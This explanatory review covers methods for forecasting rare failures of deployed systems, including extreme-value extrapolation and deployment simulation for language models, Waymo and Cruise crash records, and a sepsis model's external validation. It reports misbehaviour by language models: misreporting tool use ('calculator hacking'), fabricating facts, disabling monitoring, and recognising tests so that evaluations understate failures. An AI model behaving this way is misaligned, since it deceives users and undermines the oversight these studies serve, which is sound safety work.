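Leest and colleagues tested this on 12 public datasets of tabular records and on three prediction tasks that unfold over time, using linear models, decision trees and small neural networks. When values were missing from the 12 datasets, their estimates of the F1 score were off by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting, 0.048 for assuming no change and 0.122 for optimal transport. Their method was also more accurate in most other comparisons. One exception was predicting loan defaults with missing values, where assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score.

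The faults were simulated, and in the main experiments the method had exact information about which ones had occurred. Its errors grew when four faults occurred at once and some were not identified. In week 9 of a 12-week demonstration on the streaming data, it correctly identified the most valuable repair, which looked slightly harmful without the reweighting. But it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The simulated faults had not caused that fall. A company relying on the estimate would not have discovered it until the labels arrived 37 days later.

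## Forecasts of language model failures checked against later data

A popular language model handles so many messages that a failure too rare to show up in testing can happen every day after release. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that even events developers never observed will become prominent in use. Anthropic and OpenAI have published methods for forecasting failures from a smaller sample, and checked the forecasts against data they had set aside or not yet looked at. Anthropic's method estimates how badly the worst query among many will go, while OpenAI's estimates how often everyday misbehaviour will occur.

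### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe reply 999 times and a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability, $p$, as the share of replies to it that show an unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test takes one reply per query and records a pass or a fail. Elicitation probabilities also show how likely the model is to fail if a query it passed is repeated.

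The method gives each query a score that rises with $p$:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions the share of queries scoring above $Q$ shrinks exponentially once $Q$ is high enough. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line, $aQ + b$, with $a$ negative. If only one query in $n$ scores above $Q$, the share is $1/n$, so

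$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

(Jones and colleagues print the second formula with the sign of $b$ reversed, which looks like a slip.)

Suppose the worst 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has 0.01. Their scores are −1.93 and −1.53. Every further tenfold increase in $n$ adds the same 0.41 to the score, and $p = e^{-e^{-Q}}$ turns the score back into a probability:

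| Worst 1 query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 0.13 |

If a model fails 1% of the time on its worst test query, its developer should expect it to fail 13% of the time on the worst of 100,000 user queries. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

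They also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply when each query gets a single answer, which is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one bad reply can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, that chance is 63%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues tested 100 to 1,000 of these queries and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful answer.

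The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000, typically. But most of these probabilities were tiny, so even a huge ratio could be a small absolute difference.

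The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer, and 34% is still high.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller but more realistic test by sampling whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. For topics where no test query had failed half the time, they forecast whether any later query would, and were right 75% of the time. They also tried multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions to the model. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no instructions in the test had produced a bad choice, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18.

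#### Failures that leave no trace in the test

Anthropic's forecast assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. That was true in these experiments because the same prompt generated both, but real users change their habits, and attackers adjust their queries to the model. Jones and colleagues leave such shifts to later work. They also did not extrapolate by more than a factor of 1,000, and they caution that a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight.

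Even with an unchanged source, a rare kind of query can spoil the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) works out how likely this is. If a share $\epsilon$ of queries belongs to a separate group with its own failures, the chance that a test of $m$ queries includes none of them, while $N$ later queries include at least one, is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right] \approx e^{-m\epsilon}\left(1-e^{-N\epsilon}\right)$$

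A group of users, perhaps people writing in an unusual mixture of languages, might make up 1 query in 100,000. With a test of 1,000 queries and a million later ones, there is a 99% chance that the group is missing from the test but appears later. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the ordinary queries, even if it fits them perfectly.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also used extreme value theory to forecast the worst unseen query, and report that it worked. They had 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, and used a random 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the other 70%. This test is much easier than Anthropic's because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and both contained paraphrases of the same requests.

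Measuring elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation, since a probability of one in a million needs millions of replies to a single query. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reduce the computation by repeatedly shifting it to partial replies that seem more likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal numbers. Their method resembles the multilevel splitting that engineers use in vehicle simulators. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using more precise estimates of this kind in Anthropic's forecast. That would make each point on the line more accurate, but it wouldn't reveal a group of queries that the test had missed.

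### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, starts from what users have actually asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
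3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model that labels replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The sampled conversations already contain the operational profile, so nobody has to list the conditions of use or guess how common each is. Because the method replaces only one reply per conversation, it can't show how a user and the new model would affect each other over many turns. In early trials, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

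Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four OpenAI models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the graders for deceptive behaviour could read that reasoning. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine involved misalignment or signs that the model suspected a test. The data came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations, and excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

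The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strictest test. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't influence the revised forecasts. The team made its estimates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

### How well the rates matched

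Deployment simulation's most impressive result was in predicting whether types of harmful content would become more or less common. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 and an older test also gave a prediction. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%). The older tests, which reuse difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got it right in 7 (54%). Three of their six misses were on extremist content, where they had found no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Excluding those three cases narrows the lead to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

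Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change since GPT-5.2.

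These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
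| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row would have been very useful to a developer before release, but those in the last two would have been badly misleading. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same. It was better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and excluding only the fabricated facts category would have made the simulation better on average.

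The simulation came closer to the actual rates than estimates from the older tests did in 6 of 9 categories. A significance test gives $p = 0.047$, but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The same test gives $p = 0.13$ for the forecasts registered before release. The evidence that the method predicts exact rates better than the older tests is therefore still weak.

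OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. A factor of 1.5 is good enough for many decisions, but nobody can tell beforehand which forecasts will be badly wrong.

#### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment that the team found in ChatGPT during this period. The model, starting with GPT-5.1, would use its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team later simulated that release and found that the automated audit would have caught the behaviour before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about.

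For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. By the 3/p rule, finding no examples in that many conversations would rule out any new kind more common than about 1 in 230,000. Williams and colleagues claim to rule out only those more common than 1 in 35,000, because they assume that the audit needs ten examples to detect a new behaviour and allow for up to ten new behaviours at once. Even this weaker claim depends on the audit never missing a behaviour with ten examples, which they assume but don't measure.

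### Where the errors came from

The 21-fold error on calculator hacking may have occurred because GPT-5.4's users asked for different things than GPT-5.2's users had, or because the simulated conditions differed from the real ones.

To separate these, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and the requests are the same as in real use, so any difference in rates must come from the simulation or from chance. The team then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users, which isolates the effect of the change in requests.

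Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

Later results partly support their optimism. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in July, simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave rates of harmful content with a median error of only 1.2-fold. But that figure doesn't cover calculator hacking, and it comes from reproducing the behavior of a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting that of a new one.

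According to the same report, OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with the real rates. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. New models arrive every few months, so developers will probably still be tempted to improve the method before anyone has checked the last forecast.

Changes in use also matter, though they caused fewer of the worst errors. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, but new tools, world events or the time of year could still change what people ask. They warn against relying on the method when a model gains a major new ability, because old conversations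 contain no requests for it.

### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may call other software hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Replaying its work later is hard because the files and services have changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI's answer is to have a second language model make up the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the second model several aids:

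- the record of the original task, so that a repeated command could get the same response;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely;
- a database of past commands and responses;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

They then showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation of each task. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But both the judge and the tool simulator were versions of GPT-5.4, and a more capable judge might tell the two apart more often. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a newer judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time.

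OpenAI checked the simulation more directly by comparing its rates of misbehaviour with known rates. When GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex tasks, the simulated rates roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error.

### Why models recognise tests

If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, the test underestimates its failure rate. Conversely, a model can be careless with a real task because it mistakes the task for an exercise. OpenAI notes that awareness of being tested has already affected alignment evaluation results for current models.

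Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of ordinary tests. In its reasoning, it cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing school assignments.

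Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations from two groups of alignment tests. The rate in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. According to a comment under a forum summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a tool error or an unexpected file change can trigger this reasoning. Both also happen in real use.

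The coding simulation for GPT-6 Astra was less convincing on this point. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. It found 34 by Astra and 73 by Sol, which suggests that Astra is about half as likely to take such actions. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

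OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this only accounts for suspicions that the models wrote down. The same report found that Astra's written reasoning had become less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and the graders relied on that reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could be due to the graders missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI also points out that several different models had produced the original traffic, so the 0.76% isn't a clean comparison.

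Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had the same problem when it evaluated Astra. References to a possible test appeared in the model's reasoning in 41% of samples at one level of effort and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence either way.

### A version for outside auditors

Only the developer has the private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with real rates.

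The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Estimates this accurate can separate common failures from rare ones, but often can't distinguish 10 cases per 100,000 from 100. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

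GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though the original WildChat conversations can't have contained this failure. The estimates were much worse overall for the six categories most connected with tools and longer tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll say errors were about 37 times as large as elsewhere. This seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6-fold over eight misalignment categories, which include those six, so the two figures are probably different kinds of average.

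Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised that average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but estimates of how often a model conceals uncertainty got about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. Nobody compared the other companies' results with their real traffic, so this doesn't replicate the forecasts. OpenAI ran all the checks against production data, using its own graders. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test how well public conversations predict the safety of their own models, which would show whether the method works beyond ChatGPT.

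### Failures too rare to sample

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would happen about 100 times on a service with a billion conversations. OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that developers still need to search for severe failures deliberately.

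Anthropic's method is meant for this range. It can forecast a failure that hasn't yet occurred, but only if someone has first named the failure and measured how close each query comes to it. Deployment simulation can find a behaviour that nobody had thought of, as long as it is common enough to appear in the sample. Anthropic checked its extrapolation on more queries from the same generator, which shows that the mathematics can work when nothing else changes. OpenAI used a much harder test, comparing its forecasts with real use, where requests, software and instructions had all changed.

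A developer could combine these methods by measuring elicitation probabilities on a random sample of real conversations and fitting the tail of the distribution to those probabilities. This would remove the dependence on machine-written queries. Williams and colleagues instead propose importance sampling of risky conversations. Importance sampling, like testing in a driving simulator, helps only with dangers the developer already knows about.

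### Predicting success from a task's demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to predict whether a model will succeed at a task it hasn't been tried on by describing tasks and models on the same scales. A language model rates each question's demands on 18 scales, such as attention, reasoning or specialist knowledge. The model under test is assigned an ability level on each scale based on its past results. A separate program learns to predict from a new question's ratings whether the model will answer it correctly.

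With a single scale, the simplest version of this idea is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{demand})}}$$

A model with an ability of 3 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with a demand of 3, a 73% chance at a demand of 2 and a 27% chance at 4. The order of difficulty matters more than the topic, so it is still possible to predict the result on a question from an unfamiliar field.

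Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. It predicted success on individual questions better than methods that use only the question's text, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. All the questions had known answers, so the result doesn't show how accurate the predictions would be in real use. To forecast how often a model will fail in real use, a company would also have to rate a representative sample of its users' requests.

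Demand ratings could show a law firm, before it pays for a trial, that a model will probably struggle with a certain type of contract. They would not help predict calculator hacking, where the model could easily do the arithmetic but falsely reported having searched.

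## Records of systems in use: robotaxis and medical tools

Once a system is in use, its operator can divide the number of failures by the miles driven or the patients seen. This gives a failure rate under the real operational profile, without simulating anything or guessing how common each condition is. But somebody has to notice and record each failure, and the rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Robotaxis have better records than most systems because crashes are hard to miss. A missed diagnosis may not be discovered for years, so much of the evidence on medical tools comes from hospitals that went back and checked past cases.

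### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's own safety page, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark (0.67 against 3.77). Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the benchmark rate. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rate was 0.01 per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

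Nobody measured the 3.77 directly. Waymo's researchers built it as follows:

1. They took police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from the areas where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. They counted vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
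3. They weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there.
4. They raised the result to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, puts these at 32% of injury crashes.

The third step uses the same weighting as a forecast from an operational profile. Suppose human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 30% of their driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, their overall rate is 2.9. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.4.

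The fourth step corrects for injury crashes that are never reported to police. If police hear about only 68% of them, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, or 47% more. Without this correction the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The company concedes that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit its cities, and it gives no margin of error for the correction. It makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and its rate for those is 82% lower. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, presented the method and covered 56.7 million miles.

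### The insurance institute's count

People don't report all their crashes. To account for this, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, removed the robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, rather than adding people's unreported crashes.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they merged duplicates. They dropped incidents on private property, those with a human driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. They then read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

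Waymo had driven about 50 million miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers could roughly check their judgments against mentions of police involvement in the files. They found such mentions for 68% of the crashes they had marked as reportable and only 16% of those they had marked as not reportable. The study still isn't fully independent of Waymo, because the company supplied the mileage data.

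| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Teoh and colleagues: all reportable crashes, Waymo against humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 3% more |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | not studied |

The first two columns of figures are Waymo's and run to June 2026. The Austin result in the last column is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Two crashes are too few to show much about how Waymo compares with human drivers in Austin, since one fewer would have made its crash rate about half the human rate.

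The San Francisco figures are harder to reconcile. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the institute found 35% fewer crashes overall and 76% fewer with injuries. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the institute's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the institute's benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars spend their time. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the city's result may also be weaker because "police-reportable" is an inconsistent measure.

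The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, but it would be hard to eliminate the advantage altogether. Waymo's own rate of 0.67, which includes every alleged injury, is 55% lower than the institute's overall human rate of 1.49, which includes only injuries the police recorded. This difference in counting favors the human drivers, though the two rates also cover different periods and mixes of cities.

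### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver may be too low a standard for robotaxis, as Streetsblog's headline implies, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a robotaxi "safe", and say it is equally legitimate to ask how robotaxis compare with how well a person *could* drive. But no one knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

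Many human-driven cars are also old and lack modern safety features. Waymo has better evidence on this point. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. In this study, which Waymo helped produce, vehicle age explains very little of the gap.

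A third problem is that robotaxis often drive around empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty car. In 19% of those crashes, someone was hurt or it was unclear whether anyone was, compared with 45% of crashes with people in the Waymo. This makes the injury figures look better than the driving alone would justify. It can't explain the 68% reduction in all crashes, though. It also can't explain the airbag figures, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

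Robotaxi companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and Waymo was the only operator in the study that published enough data to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same files, but nobody outside the company can say whether that was a lot for the distance its cars drove. Nearly all the written accounts of crashes had passages blacked out. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results are evidence of safety "on a limited scale" but that the data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, which should reduce the number of reports.

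Raw counts of failures can't substitute for failure rates, because counts also rise as a system is used more. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

### Why the death rate is still open

Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that the RAND calculation requires. But that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its category for serious injuries and deaths contains about three crashes. If one was fatal, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

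RAND's human death rate also covers every kind of road, whereas the miles in Waymo's comparison are on city streets. The institute's data are a closer match, with human drivers involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles on surface streets, or 2.2 times per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would be involved in fatal crashes about six times. If Waymo had none, that would be strong evidence of a lower rate, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none only 0.25% of the time. If Waymo had two, the result would miss the usual 5% standard, since such a fleet would have two or fewer 6% of the time. The answer depends on one or two crashes, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

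Even a clean total would be an average over years of different software. From the end of 2024 to June 2026, the fleet averaged a little under 3 million miles a week. At that pace, a single version would have to stay in use for almost two years to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo releases new versions far more often. The company defends pooling its releases by saying that smaller groups give less statistical power and that researchers do the same for features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging what the fleet has done so far, but it gives much less assurance about next month's update, or about Atlanta, which had contributed only 8.6 million miles.

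### Failures that crash rates don't reveal

After the institute's study came out, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association argued in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge robotaxis by data over millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident. That is good advice for judging whether robotaxis crash less than human drivers, but poor advice for finding new faults, because a crash rate can keep falling while a fleet repeatedly makes a dangerous mistake that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Investigators can find and explain such a fault from a single incident, though they can't tell from it how common the fault is.

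#### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of her, even though her legs were visible in a side camera's view.

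Pulling over is normally right after a minor bump, but it was disastrous here because of an unusual chain of events that began with another driver's collision. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the $3/p$ rule, ruling out even the more frequent end of that range would take 30 million miles without such a crash. A search in simulation might have found the failure sooner, but only if the simulator could represent a person trapped under the car and someone had set the search to continue past the first impact.

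Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. NHTSA later reached a settlement with the company over its failure to report the crash fully, which shows that official records can be incomplete because they depend on what operators report. Teoh and colleagues say the Cruise crash and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

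#### School buses

Waymo's cars have long been programmed to avoid blocking buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer submits, reports that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out. The fault came from an unintended interaction between the old feature and the new prediction method, so tests of the earlier software couldn't have exposed it.

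Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and every affected car had a fix by 17 November. The report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in any crash rate.

The problem continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the software alone would have missed this mistake, because a person made it. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, so the incident doesn't show that Waymo was worse than the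 drivers around it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

#### Freeway construction zones

The construction-zone failures matter most to anyone who judges safety by mileage. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents in which Waymos drove into freeway construction zones. One happened on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. This clustering undermines calculations that treat miles as independent, because if one car mishandles an unusual road closure, the next car running the same software is likely to mishandle it too.

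After its cars ignored ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet responded to closures. In May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a lane, and Waymo paused freeway driving again. It said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Tests that covered construction zones and other hazards separately could easily have missed the first of these causes.

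Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In early November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that state officials noted these incidents came after the corrective actions that had followed May. Waymo says the construction-zone cases involved no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway driving elsewhere. It filed another recall on 19 November while still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

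Both crash comparisons above exclude freeways, so the 82% and 68% figures are not evidence about the roads where this happened. Waymo extended its operational design domain to freeways before it had driven enough miles there to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. As with the school buses, the car detected the hazard but then made the wrong decision, so a test that scored only perception could have missed the fault.

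### A sepsis alarm in a hospital that didn't build it

Medicine has no equivalent of a crash count per million miles. An alternative is external validation, in which researchers test a model on patients from a place that had no part in developing it. The best-known example concerns Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals. Epic supplied a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it with little independent evidence of its accuracy. The model was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a deep network, but a hospital buying either one faces the same lack of independent evidence.

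Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

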